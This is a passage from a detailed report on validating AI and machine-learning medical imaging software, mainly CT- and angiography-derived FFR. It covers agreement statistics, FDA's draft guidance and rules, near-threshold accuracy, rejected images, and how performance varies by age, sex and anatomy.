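The factor of 1.96 assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. A Bland–Altman plot shows each difference against the average of the two values, so readers can see whether the errors grow as the disease gets worse. The mean absolute error ignores direction, so it is the same for software that always reads 0.05 too low and software that reads 0.05 too low half the time and 0.05 too high the other half.

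A hypothetical program with a bias of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08 has limits of agreement of about −0.18 and 0.14. If a patient's software value is 0.78, the wire value, which is the software value minus the difference, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64, a serious narrowing, to 0.96, a nearly healthy artery. The best single guess is 0.80, exactly the treatment threshold, so the doctor learns very little from the software about which side this patient is on. The same program's mean absolute error is about 0.07, which sounds much more reassuring.

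This calculation assumes that errors at 0.78 are typical of errors elsewhere. A table split by the software's own result, like the one in HeartFlow's 2014 label, avoids that assumption.

The limits of agreement are easy to confuse with the confidence interval for the bias, which shows only how precisely a study has estimated the average difference. With 500 arteries, the invented program's bias would have a confidence interval of roughly −0.027 to −0.013. A larger study would narrow that interval but not the limits of agreement, because measuring more arteries doesn't make the software more consistent.

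Deming regression looks for errors that change across the range. It fits the line

software = a + b × wire

by choosing a and b to minimise

Σ (software − a − b × wire)² / (λ + b²)

where λ is the variance of the software's random error divided by that of the wire's. Ordinary regression treats the wire as exact, which makes the slope look too shallow. If the two methods agree on average at every level, a is 0 and b is 1. If a is 0.18 and b is 0.8, the software is right at 0.90 but reads 0.66 when the wire reads 0.60. In a study made up mostly of healthy arteries, the average bias would hardly reveal this. But Deming regression describes only the line, so a maker has to report the scatter around it separately.

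The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = V_patients / (V_patients + V_methods + V_error)

V_methods is the variation due to a consistent difference between software and wire, and V_error is the remaining random variation. Bias lowers this version of the ICC but does not affect ordinary correlation. This ICC still depends on the mix of patients, so between the two studies compared above it would fall from about 0.88 to 0.60 with no change in the software's errors.

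### Statistics for grades

For ordinal grades, researchers usually report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses:

κ = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E)

For each pair of grades, O is the share of patients who received that pair from the software and the reference standard, and E is the share expected by chance. The weight w sets how much each disagreement counts. With linear weights, a two-grade error counts twice as much as a one-grade error, and with quadratic weights, it counts four times as much.

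The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. Suppose software and the reference standard both assign each of five grades equally often, differ by one grade in 30% of patients, and agree in the rest. Kappa is 0.63 with no partial credit, 0.81 with linear weights and 0.93 with quadratic weights. Readers can't interpret a reported kappa of 0.93 without knowing which weights were used.

Kappa also depends on how common severe disease is. Suppose software sorts patients into severe and not severe, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 each. It agrees with the reference standard in 90% of patients, however many of them have severe disease. What changes is the agreement expected by chance:

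| | Half the patients severe | 5% of patients severe |
|---|---|---|
| Share the software calls severe | 50% | 14% |
| Actual agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.824 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80 | (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.43 |

A hospital that compared two products by their kappas could therefore choose the worse one because its maker had tested it on sicker patients. Makers could prevent this by publishing the full table of software grades against reference grades. Anyone could then calculate kappa with any weights they preferred and see whether the software's errors were mostly overestimates or underestimates.

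### What FDA's two documents name

FDA's 2025 draft and the June 2026 rule for machine-learning measurement software, as published in the Federal Register, each give examples of suitable statistics.

| Statistic | 2025 draft (not binding) | June 2026 rule (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and limits of agreement | Yes, as Bland–Altman analysis | Yes, as Bland–Altman plots |
| Mean absolute error | Yes | Only as "error metrics" |
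| Deming regression | Yes | No |
| Intraclass correlation | No | No |
| Weighted kappa | No | No |

The draft also lists scatter plots and root mean squared error, which resembles the mean absolute error but gives large errors more weight. Both lists are only examples, so a maker may still report an ICC or a kappa. The ICC's absence from the lists does little harm, because its value depends on which patients are studied.

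The draft recommends neither kappa nor any other measure of agreement for a grade such as stage 2 of 4, and FDA's 2022 guidance on measurements excludes such grades. For software that sorts patients into several risk groups, the draft suggests likelihood ratios, which show how much a result raises or lowers the odds of disease.

### Measured agreement for estimated FFR

*Agreement of Fractional Flow Reserve Estimated by Computed Tomography* (Faulder, Prematunga and colleagues, 2024) pooled 43 studies of CT-based products, using values for 5,883 arteries taken from published graphs. The software's values were on average 0.01 lower than those measured with a pressure wire, with limits of agreement of −0.23 to 0.21. The correlation was 0.67, and the software put 82.2% of the arteries on the same side of 0.80 as the wire did.

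The pooled limits are much wider than those in HeartFlow's main study, which are about −0.17 to 0.11. The analysis may slightly exaggerate this difference, because overlapping points on the graphs were lost, and most of those came from arteries where the two methods agreed well. On the other hand, the graphs showed only arteries that both methods had managed to measure. Many of the researchers had ties to the makers, including those behind 15 of the 18 HeartFlow studies.

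Faulder and colleagues advise doctors that the wire value is likely to be very close to the software's, citing the average difference of 0.01. Their own limits of agreement contradict this. They label these limits a confidence interval, which may have caused the misreading. The average difference is small because the errors nearly cancel out across thousands of arteries, but an individual patient's result can still be wrong by 0.15.

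The software cleared 459 arteries that were significant by wire measurement. Half of them had a wire value of 0.75 or lower, at or below the bottom of the grey zone, so the misclassified arteries were not all borderline.

Agreement also depends on where along the artery the value is read, because estimated FFR tends to fall along the artery's length. *Non-invasive physiological assessment of coronary artery obstruction on coronary computed tomography angiography* reports that early studies used the lowest value anywhere in the artery, which made narrowings look worse. The review describes values taken one to two centimetres beyond the narrowing as the most representative. Makers should therefore test their software at the point where they tell doctors to read the result.

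### Accuracy close to the threshold

Overall accuracy depends heavily on how many arteries have wire values near the 0.80 threshold. In the 2018 study *Diagnostic Performance of In‐Procedure Angiography‐Derived Quantitative Flow Reserve*, 32% of the narrowings had a wire value between 0.75 and 0.85. If software were right in 65% of arteries in that range and 95% of the others, its overall accuracy would be about 85% in that study, but 77% in a hospital where 60% of the arteries were in that range.

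The software is less accurate near the threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy of computed tomography-derived fractional flow reserve*, Cook and colleagues (2017) combined five studies with 908 arteries. When the software gave a value between 0.70 and 0.80, it was right only 46.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for values above 0.90. In the larger 2024 analysis, accuracy was lowest, at 67%, for a software value of 0.78, and was above 80% only for values below 0.64 or above 0.85.

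The newer figure is better, but it still means that one in three patients with a software result of 0.78 doesn't have a significant narrowing when measured with the wire. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of patients. A software result of 0.78 counts as correct whenever the wire measurement is 0.80 or lower, so accuracy at that value rises with the share of patients who have significant disease.

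Other studies define "near the threshold" by the wire's value, which usually makes the software look more accurate. A CT-based product was right in about 80% of 133 arteries with a wire value between 0.75 and 0.85, according to *CT-FFR by expanding coronary tree with Newton–Krylov–Schwarz method*. *Angiography-Based Fractional Flow Reserve* reports 87% in the same range for FFRangio, which works from angiograms. These figures are useful to engineers, but a doctor reading the software's report knows only the software's value, so makers should report accuracy by that value as well.

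Results from Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative diagnostic performance and stability of deep learning- and CFD-based CT-FFR*, show how a narrow definition of the grey zone can make software that reads too low look accurate. They tested two Chinese CT-based products and reported that they correctly classified 86.4% and 84.6% of grey-zone arteries. But the grey zone included only arteries with a wire value of 0.75 to 0.80, all of which were significant, so software that reads too low would do well. Both products read too low in these arteries, by about 0.09 on average. Across the whole study, their specificity was only 59.3% and 63.2%.

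Zhou and colleagues also called the agreement good because most points on the Bland–Altman plot lay within the limits. Most points will lie within the limits for almost any software, however inaccurate, because the limits are calculated from the same points and widen as the errors grow.

### Angiogram-based products in independent hands

Early studies of angiogram-based products, beginning in 2013, were encouraging. The 2020 review *Angiography‐Derived Fractional Flow Reserve* lists limits of agreement from about ±0.10 to ±0.16, narrower than those later found for CT-based software.

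The products did less well in an independent test. *Anonymous Comparison of Various Angiography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve Software* (Ninomiya, Serruys and colleagues, 2023) compared five of them on 390 arteries. One investigator matched each angiogram to the spot where the wire had taken its reading. Analysts who didn't know the wire results or the other products' results then worked from the same two views. The AUCs were between 0.73 and 0.75, whereas the makers' validation studies had reported 0.93 to 0.97. Measuring only the percentage of narrowing on the angiogram gave an AUC of 0.65.

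The makers may not be entirely to blame for the gap. AUC falls when a study contains more borderline arteries, and some products may work better when the operator chooses the views. But all five products analyzed the same views of the same arteries, so the study is good evidence that they performed about equally under those conditions. Collet and colleagues' accuracy figure of about 75% is close to these AUCs, but an AUC of 0.75 doesn't mean that the software classifies 75% of arteries correctly.

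Ninomiya and colleagues concluded that large trials were needed to confirm the software's clinical value. Since then, patients in FAVOR III Europe have done worse when treatment was guided by QFR than by a pressure wire, while those in FAST III have done about equally well with vFFR and the wire.

Newer software relies more on machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve in Routine Clinical Practice* (Ben-Assa, Samuels and colleagues, 2026) tested AutocathFFR, which estimates FFR from angiograms and was trained on angiograms paired with wire measurements. An independent laboratory ran it on 504 arteries. The estimates had no average bias, and the limits of agreement were ±0.15. The software put 93.8% of the arteries on the correct side of 0.80, and 91.4% of those with wire values between 0.75 and 0.85.

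That last result is surprisingly good for software with errors of this size. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the wire values were spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85, the software would put only about 62% of those arteries on the correct side of the threshold. Perhaps most errors were tiny and a few were very large. Or the software may have reported values farther from the threshold than the wire values were, such as 0.70 for an artery at 0.78 and 0.90 for one at 0.82. Such software would sort patients well but mislead a doctor who used it to judge how far a patient was from the threshold.

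The study also excluded arteries with heavy calcification or several narrowings, and the analysts chose narrowings that were clearly visible in two views. The reported ICC of 0.305 is probably a misprint, since the paper gives the same value for the intercept of the regression line. The other results imply an ICC of about 0.58.

### When the software disagrees with itself

*Repeatability and quality assessment of QFR in the FAVOR III Europe trial* (Kristensen, Holm and colleagues, January 2026) reported how closely QFR values agreed when the same angiograms were analysed again. Hospitals had calculated QFR for 1,233 arteries during the trial. Two observers in an expert laboratory repeated the analysis without knowing the hospitals' results and obtained a value for 1,191 of those arteries.

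The mean difference between the hospital's and the laboratory's values was only 0.02, but the limits of agreement were −0.26 to 0.29. These limits are wider than those between CT-based software and the wire in the 2024 analysis, even though both values came from the same method and the same images. The hospital and the laboratory put the artery on the same side of the threshold in 72% of cases.

Poor repeatability limits how well software can agree with anything else. The limits of agreement between hospital and laboratory QFR readings imply a standard deviation of about 0.14 for the difference between them. If both contributed equally, a single reading would have a random error of about 0.14 / √2, or 0.10. Even with no bias and error-free wire measurements, QFR's limits of agreement with the wire would then be about ±0.19. The hospitals' readings were probably more variable than the laboratory's,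 so the limits for ordinary use would probably be wider.

Better training would help, but probably not enough. The variation was larger when the hospital's analysis was poor, yet Kristensen and colleagues rated only 8% of the analyses as poor or very poor. It was also larger with poor angiograms, more extensive disease and diabetes, which the operator can do little about during the analysis. The study can't show whose values were more accurate, because these patients had been assigned to QFR instead of the wire.

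A maker should test repeatability with ordinary hospital staff as well as its own analysts. FDA's draft suggests summarising the results with the standard deviation or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average). It adds that repeatability tests are relatively cheap because they don't need a reference standard.

### Several arteries from one patient

When a study includes several arteries from the same patient, a rough formula shows how many independent arteries they are worth:

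effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of arteries, m is the average number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the software's errors in the same patient. HeartFlow's main study included 484 arteries, about 1.9 per patient. If ρ were 0.5, they would provide as much information as about 330 independent arteries, and confidence intervals calculated as if all 484 were independent would be about 17% too narrow.

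The problem grows quickly with repeated images. CRESCOM's knee test had nearly ten readings per person, so with the same ρ, its confidence intervals should be more than twice as wide as the published ones.

FDA's draft recommends methods made for clustered data, or the bootstrap. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws patients at random from the study, with repeats allowed, keeps all of each patient's arteries together, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is. Drawing individual arteries instead would wrongly treat arteries from the same patient as independent.

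### Images the software rejects

Excluding rejected images can raise a product's reported accuracy. Suppose a maker tests software on 1,000 patients. The software rejects the images of 100 patients and estimates severity correctly for 837 of the other 900. The maker could advertise an accuracy of 93%, but if the software would have been wrong about every rejected patient, its accuracy across all 1,000 would be only 83.7%.

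FDA's draft recommends doing this worst-case calculation and reporting the share of images rejected. It gives the example of two phone apps that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects images more readily. That app will probably appear more accurate, because some of the images it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases.

Rejection rates for CT-based FFR vary from 2.9% to 13% between studies, according to *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment*. If 13% of scans are rejected and all of them are counted as errors, software that is correct on every remaining scan would have an accuracy of 87%.

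Rejecting scans can also change which test looks better. In the Dutch PACIFIC study, CT-based FFR had an AUC of 0.94 for individual arteries, compared with 0.87 for positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow in the heart with a radioactive tracer. *Emerging quantitative CCTA imaging biomarkers for cardiovascular risk stratification* notes that this advantage holds only where the CT images were good enough to analyse.

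The worst case is a limit rather than a realistic estimate, and it penalizes software for rejecting doubtful scans. A patient whose scan is rejected can have another test, which is usually safer than acting on a wrong number. A maker therefore shouldn't report the worst case without the rejection rate and the accuracy on accepted images. With those figures, a hospital can work out how many patients will need a second test and how far to trust the results for the rest.

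### Setting a limit from the consequences

None of these statistics shows how much error is acceptable. FDA's draft asks makers to give clinical reasons for their success criteria. They should also compare each criterion with the less favorable end of the confidence interval, not just with the result, so that a small study is less likely to pass by luck.

The most direct way to set an acceptable error is to start from what an error would do to the patient. Suppose cardiologists decide that it makes little difference whether they treat an artery between 0.75 and 0.80, but that software should rarely clear one at 0.75 or below by giving it a value above 0.80. They might allow it to clear no more than 5% of arteries with a wire value of exactly 0.75. Unbiased software would then need errors with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. If the standard deviation were 0.08, it would clear about 27%.

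The objection is that somebody has to choose the 5%, usually with little evidence about how much the errors harm patients. A limit of 0.03 would also exclude products that are much better than a doctor's visual estimate. There is even less evidence for knee grades, since hardly anyone has studied what happens to patients whose grade is one step too high.

### Setting a limit from disagreement between experts

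A maker can instead ask whether the software disagrees with experts more than they disagree with one another. The statistician Nancy Obuchowski and colleagues developed tests of this idea, known as interchangeability. For grades, the calculation is:

excess disagreement = (how often two experts agree) − (how often the software and an expert agree)

Suppose two experts give the same knee grade 70% of the time, and the software matches an expert 67% of the time. The software therefore disagrees with an expert 3 percentage points more often than another expert does. If the maker set a margin of 5 points in advance and the upper end of the confidence interval for this difference is 4.6 points, the software passes. A hospital could then replace one of the experts with the software without noticing much more disagreement.

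This approach suits ordinal grades because it doesn't assume that the experts are always right. But poor experts make the test easier to pass. In PathAI's validation, two pathologists gave the same inflammation score only 45.3% of the time, so with a 5-point margin, software could pass while disagreeing with a pathologist in more than half of all cases. Software could also pass by doing well on the common mild cases while missing the rare severe ones, unless the maker tested each grade separately.

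Estimated FFR fares much worse by the same reasoning. Two wire readings of the same artery differ with a standard deviation of about 0.02. CT-based estimates differ from wire readings by several times as much, so they are far from interchangeable with a second wire reading.

### Setting a limit from an earlier device

For a maker using the 510(k) route, the earlier product's performance is an obvious starting point. DEEPVESSEL FFR, whose earlier device was HeartFlow's software, is an example. According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, the maker's targets were 75% sensitivity and 70% specificity per artery. In 311 arteries from 244 patients, the software achieved 86.9% sensitivity and 86.7% specificity, and the lower ends of both confidence intervals were above the targets. The software also met a preset limit for repeatability, which the summary doesn't give.

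These targets were stricter than HeartFlow's original 65% and 55%, but well below what HeartFlow's software had achieved. A product with a true specificity of 75% could have passed in a large enough study, even though it would raise false alarms in 25% of healthy arteries, compared with about 14% in HeartFlow's main study. If later makers took that product as their starting point, standards could fall without anyone intending it.

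The two products were also tested on different patients, so any difference in their results could partly reflect how difficult the arteries were. The remedy in FDA's draft is to test the software and its comparator on the same patients or data. A new maker could run both products on the same scans, with wire measurements for every artery, and set its margin relative to the earlier product's results on those scans instead of the target that product once had to meet.

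## Performance by age, sex and anatomy

Software can meet its targets for overall agreement and still do badly in one subgroup, which is a set of patients or images that share a feature such as age, sex or the artery affected. Suppose software has a sensitivity of 0.92 in 85% of the arteries with significant narrowings, but only 0.70 in the other 15%, which contain heavy calcium deposits. Its overall sensitivity is:

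0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.89

A hospital that sees only the 0.89 can't tell that the software misses three in ten of the significant narrowings in heavily calcified arteries.

The overall figure does limit how bad a subgroup's result can be, but only loosely. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case:

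lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x

In this formula, x is the subgroup's share of the tested patients, and all the software's errors are assumed to occur in that subgroup. Studies of Lunit Insight CXR, which looks for disease in chest X-rays, reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and on average 47% of their patients were women. The sensitivity in women could therefore be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. Because sensitivity counts only patients with the disease, x should really be the subgroup's share of those patients, which can differ from its share of everyone tested.

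### What the US documents say

The table compares the coronary rule and the June 2026 machine-learning rule, both in the eCFR, with FDA's 2025 draft.

| | Coronary rule, 2015 (binding) | Machine-learning rule, 2026 (binding) | AI draft, 2025 (not binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Performance by age; ages of the patients studied | Not named, but covered by "demographics" | Results by age |
| Sex | "Gender" of the patients studied | Not named, but covered by "demographics" | Results by sex |
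| Race and ethnicity | Race or ethnicity of the patients studied | Not named, but covered by "demographics" | Results by race and ethnicity |
| Disease | Performance by other illnesses and disease stability | Enough test cases with confounders and other diseases | Results by disease variables; data that represent the range of severity |
| Anatomy | Range of vessel sizes; results by vessel and segment where applicable; warnings about anatomy | Not named | Not named |
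| Scanner and site | Performance across the intended scanners | Enough test cases for each important way of taking images | Results by equipment and clinical site |
| Numbers of patients | No minimum; confidence intervals for each measure | Enough for an estimate and confidence interval in each important cohort | "Reasonable numbers"; statistical power only for a specific claim |

The coronary rule is the most specific about anatomy. It also requires makers to report how the software performs at different ages, but for sex it requires only a description of the patients studied. A label could state that 30% of those patients were women without giving the software's accuracy in women. FDA's reviewers could still ask for that figure, because the rule gives age as only one example of a "clinical risk stratum," and sex could be another.

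The 2026 rule leaves each maker to propose the "important cohorts" for its software. The eCFR's text includes patient demographics among its examples for training data but not for test data, where a difference in performance would show up. Age and sex could still qualify there as confounders or effect modifiers (features that change how well the software works). The rule is stricter about case numbers than the other two documents, because the maker needs enough cases to characterise performance in each important cohort separately. The label's warnings about possible failures must also cover "certain subpopulations" where relevant.

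The draft's list of subgroups does not name anatomy, though its last item, "other relevant confounding factors", could include it. It would be better to name anatomy, because a maker could test every subgroup the list names and still not discover that its software does worse in one artery. If the software performs poorly in a subgroup, FDA may narrow the intended use.

The draft also refers makers to separate FDA guidance on demographic data, some of which has changed since January 2025. FDA's final guidance *Evaluation of Sex-Specific Data in Medical Device Clinical Studies* (March 2025) still covers enrolment, analysis and reporting by sex. According to *FDA reissues sex-specific data guidance after sanitizing anything considered DEI-related* (Al-Faruque, 2025), FDA revised the decade-old text to comply with President Trump's directive against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes,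 and did not adopt a modernised version that it had proposed in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

FDA's *Evaluation and Reporting of Age-, Race-, and Ethnicity-Specific Data* (2017) was still listed as final in early 2026. The AI draft cites FDA's draft revision of its 2016 guidance on collecting race and ethnicity data. A newer draft, FDA's *Study of Sex Differences in the Clinical Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025), covers drugs as well as devices. RAPS (2026) reports that FDA published it without a formal announcement and removed language about gender.

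None of this guidance is binding. FDA may name fewer demographic groups in the final AI guidance than it did in the draft, but the coronary rule would still require reporting performance by age.

In England, the NICE committee that assessed CaRi-Heart wanted any further validation to collect results by age, sex, ethnicity and whether the arteries were obstructed. Clinical experts had told NICE that doctors often underdiagnose heart disease in women, and that an objective risk score could help if it accounted for sex, ethnicity and deprivation. The committee wanted these data even though the company said its published study suggested consistent performance across subgroups.

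### Why an estimate can fail in some patients

Calcium is so bright on a CT scan that a deposit looks larger than it is. This makes the open channel beside it look too narrow, so the software calculates too large a pressure drop. Older patients tend to have more calcium, so this error will be more common in them.

The same error does more damage in a small artery. For smooth flow, the resistance of a narrowed stretch is proportional to 1/d⁴, where d is the diameter of the channel. A simple model of FFR is:

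FFR = 1 / (1 + R_narrowing / R_downstream)

R_narrowing is the resistance of the narrowing, and R_downstream is the resistance of the small vessels beyond it. Suppose the wire would read 0.80 in two arteries, and calcium makes each channel look 0.2 millimetres narrower than it is. If the true diameter is 2.0 millimetres, the narrowing's calculated resistance rises by 52% and the software reports 0.72. If the true diameter is 1.5 millimetres, the resistance rises by 77% and the software reports 0.69. Women have smaller coronary arteries than men on average, so this kind of error tends to affect them more.

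Software that works from CT scans also relies on an assumption about how far the small vessels open when a patient receives the drug used in the wire test. In some patients they open poorly. This is common in women who have chest pain without a large narrowing. Less blood then flows through a narrowing than assumed, so the wire records a smaller pressure drop and the software's value is too low.

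In 2020 Christian Tesche and colleagues measured how calcium affected the performance of a Siemens research prototype, using 482 arteries with wire measurements. The AUC was 0.85 in patients with low to intermediate calcium scores and 0.71 (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.85) in those with scores of 400 or more, so the true loss could be anything from trivial to severe. Sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between the calcium groups, but with so few heavily calcified arteries, this is weak evidence that they were the same.

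The position of the narrowing also matters. A wrong estimate in the left main artery can have serious consequences because this short trunk supplies most of the left side of the heart. But left main disease is uncommon, so a validation study may include only a few cases. A second narrowing further down can also reduce flow through the trunk and make even the wire's reading look too healthy.

Side branches can cause errors because they are thin, sometimes only a few pixels across. If the software leaves one out, it may assign that branch's blood flow to the main artery and overstate the pressure drop there. Anatomy causes different problems for angiogram-based software, as QFR's results in the circumflex artery showed in FAVOR III Europe. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden that weakness.

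The training data may not include any children. An X-ray of a growing child's knee shows gaps near the ends of the bones, where cartilage has not yet hardened. Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels, can leave coronary arteries abnormally wide. Software trained only on adults may still produce a severity estimate that looks reliable for these patients.

FDA's draft warns that a machine-learning model may use demographic information as a clue to disease if one group of patients had the disease more often in the training set. For example, if most of the older patients in a set of knee X-rays had severe arthritis, the software might give borderline knees a higher grade whenever the bones looked old. That could improve its score on similar test images but overstate the severity of arthritis in older people with mild disease.

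Performance can differ greatly by age. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives results for software that detects disease in chest X-rays but doesn't grade its severity. On CheXpert, a large public collection of images, the AUC was 0.597 in patients under 40 and 0.746 in those over 65. At the same threshold, specificity was 27% in the younger patients and 49% in the older ones. Sensitivity was almost equal (78% and 79%), so a maker who reported only sensitivity by age would have missed the difference.

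The reference standard itself sometimes works less well for one group. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained software on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. Black patients reported more pain than others. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap and the software's scores for 43%, which suggests that the X-rays showed painful damage that the usual grades miss. CRESCOM tested its software against grades from the same project, so software that agreed with them perfectly would still have missed that damage.

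### Lower accuracy or a different mix of disease

A lower figure in one subgroup doesn't prove that the software works less well on comparable patients. Suppose it finds 98% of severe narrowings and 70% of borderline ones, in men and women alike:

| | Borderline share of significant narrowings | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.90 |
| Women | 60% | 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.81 |

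The gap of 9 percentage points comes entirely from the women's milder disease. Adding more women to the training data would not necessarily close it, but improving the software near the threshold would help both sexes. A maker can show whether a gap comes from differences in severity or from software that is less accurate for one sex by reporting men's and women's results within the same bands of severity.

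How common disease is in a group also affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. In 2019 Stefan Baumann and colleagues compared the Siemens prototype with the wire in 398 arteries from men and 127 from women. The software was about equally accurate in both sexes, with a sensitivity of 78% in men and 75% in women and a specificity of 79% and 81%. Yet the wire confirmed 75% of the positive results in men and only 61% in women. The figures imply that about 45% of the men's arteries had significant disease, compared with 28% of the women's, so false alarms made up a larger share of the women's positive results. A woman deciding whether to have a catheter examination needs to know about this difference.

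Some differences between the software's results for men and women are correct. Kim and colleagues (2012) looked at narrowings in the FAME trial that appeared to block 50% to 70% of the artery. The pressure wire gave a value of 0.80 or below for 39.5% of these narrowings in men and 21.1% in women. A likely reason is that women's hearts usually have less muscle to supply, so less blood passes through a similar narrowing and the pressure falls less. Software that reports higher values in women for the same apparent narrowing may therefore be right, and in that case a maker who removed the difference would introduce an error. A fair comparison between the sexes uses the software's errors rather than its average outputs.

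### Percentiles adjusted for age and sex

Some measures of disease rise with age in nearly everyone, so a doctor may want to compare a patient with people of the same age and sex. *Coronary CT angiography evaluation with artificial intelligence for individualized medical treatment* (2025), a consensus statement by imaging experts, applies this approach to plaque, the fatty and calcified material that builds up in artery walls. The experts agreed to use age- and gender-adjusted percentile curves from two trials in patients with chest pain, DISCHARGE and SCOT-HEART. They recommend drug treatment for anyone with plaque, and high-intensity treatment at the 70th percentile of total plaque volume.

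Suppose a 50-year-old woman and a 75-year-old man both have 150 cubic millimetres of plaque, which puts her at the 90th percentile and him at the 40th (these percentiles are invented). Only she would qualify for high-intensity treatment, although he may be more likely to have a heart attack in the next ten years. Adjusting for age and sex helps doctors find people whose disease has started unusually early, but it can also make a dangerous amount of plaque look normal because it is common at that age. By definition, 30% of the men and 30% of the women in the reference population lie above the 70th percentile, whatever their rates of heart attack. The experts present their recommendations as groundwork for future trials, which could test whether treating by percentile works better than treating by the amount of plaque or by overall risk.

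Reporting plaque as a percentile can also cancel or create errors. Suppose software overstates plaque by 10% in small arteries, which women tend to have. If the same software produced the reference curves, the curve for women is probably too high too, and much of the error cancels. If the curves came from a product without this error, women's percentiles will be too high. A maker that reports percentiles should therefore show, for each sex and age band, that its software gives the same volumes as the software behind the curves.

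FFR doesn't need this adjustment. The 0.80 threshold comes from trials that applied it to men and women of different ages, and an FFR measurement already reflects how much heart muscle the artery supplies.

### What makers disclose

An American hospital that wants subgroup results will usually start with FDA's public summaries, but most of them contain none. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and set aside 586 that had no relevant evidence on any of the topics they were studying. Subgroup results or similar evidence about differences between groups appeared in 130 summaries, which is 25% of the remaining 519 and about 12% of all those screened. Among the 519, the share with such evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

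Other audits give quite different figures because they count different things. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of their summaries, 31 (4.5%) described the demographics of the people tested, and 60 (8.7%) reported some assessment of bias, meaning differences between groups. Of those 60, 49 covered sex and 37 covered age. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers 903 devices and reports higher shares, but only among the 505 with a clinical performance study. Of those 505, 28.7% had sex-specific data and 23.2% had data on age subgroups. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 81.6% of summaries did not give patients' ages.

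Journal articles seldom report subgroup results in full either. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products and found only 77 that gave both the number of patients in a demographic subgroup and the results for it. For heart imaging, 7 of 68 studies reported any results by subgroup. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to do so, and neither company funding nor authors' ties to the maker made a significant difference. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any approved product in Japan, and results by scanner manufacturer for three. One of the three, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones.

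FDA may have seen data that the summary leaves out, so a missing result doesn't mean that nobody ran the test. This seems likely for DEEPVESSEL FFR. FDA (2022) lists its clearance under the coronary rule, so the maker had to report performance by age and put results by vessel on the label. But the summary reproduced by Innolitics gives only overall figures, combined from four American and four European sites. It omits the patients' ages, the number of women, and accuracy by artery, calcium and scanner.

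The published percentages imply that about 115 of the 311 arteries had significant disease. If a third of those were in women, a sensitivity of 87% in women would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Publishing the figure would have shown doctors that it was still uncertain whether the software works as well in women as in men.

The same company's newer product, DEEPVESSEL Plaque, measures plaque and grades narrowing. The summary FDA published with its June 2026 clearance describes the test patients in much more detail. They were 91 men and 56 women aged 22 to 88, and included 72 White, 35 Hispanic, 22 Asian and 4 Black patients. The company trained the software on scans from China and Europe and tested it at three American sites, which is a more demanding test than using patients similar to those in the training data.

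The summary describes results as "consistent" across arteries, severity, scanners and demographics but gives no figures for these subgroups. Of the 147 patients, 61 had clinically significant narrowing. If it was equally common in both sexes, about 23 of them were women, and a sensitivity of 90% in those women would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Only four scans came from Black patients, too few to support any conclusion about that group. The company also combined results for the left main artery with those for the large artery it feeds at the front of the heart, so the combined results could hide poor performance in the left main. The product is indicated only for patients aged 22 and over, so doctors can see that it is not meant for children.

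### Whether small subgroups are worth testing

The usual objection to subgroup tests is that most of them are too small to be useful and some will produce false alarms. The approximate 95% margin of error for a sensitivity p, measured in n patients with the disease, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a sensitivity of 0.90, the margin of error is about 0.03 with 400 diseased patients and 0.11 with 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 in men to 0.80 in women, a maker needs about 200 diseased patients of each sex. Detecting a drop to 0.85 takes about 680 of each. If 30% of patients have significant disease and 40% are women, finding 200 diseased women means taking wire measurements in nearly 1,700 people, compared with 254 in HeartFlow's main study.

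The more comparisons a maker runs, the more likely it is to find a difference that is due only to chance. If software performs equally well in every group and the maker runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The 1988 report of ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin for heart attacks, illustrated this by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but appeared slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra.

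This is a good reason not to treat every subgroup result as a pass or a fail, but it doesn't justify withholding the results. FDA sensibly proposes in its draft that a subgroup needs statistical power only if the maker makes a specific claim about it, but should still include enough patients for the result to be meaningful. Makers can also limit false alarms by choosing in advance a few subgroups where a known mechanism gives reason to expect differences, such as heavy calcium, small arteries and each main coronary artery.

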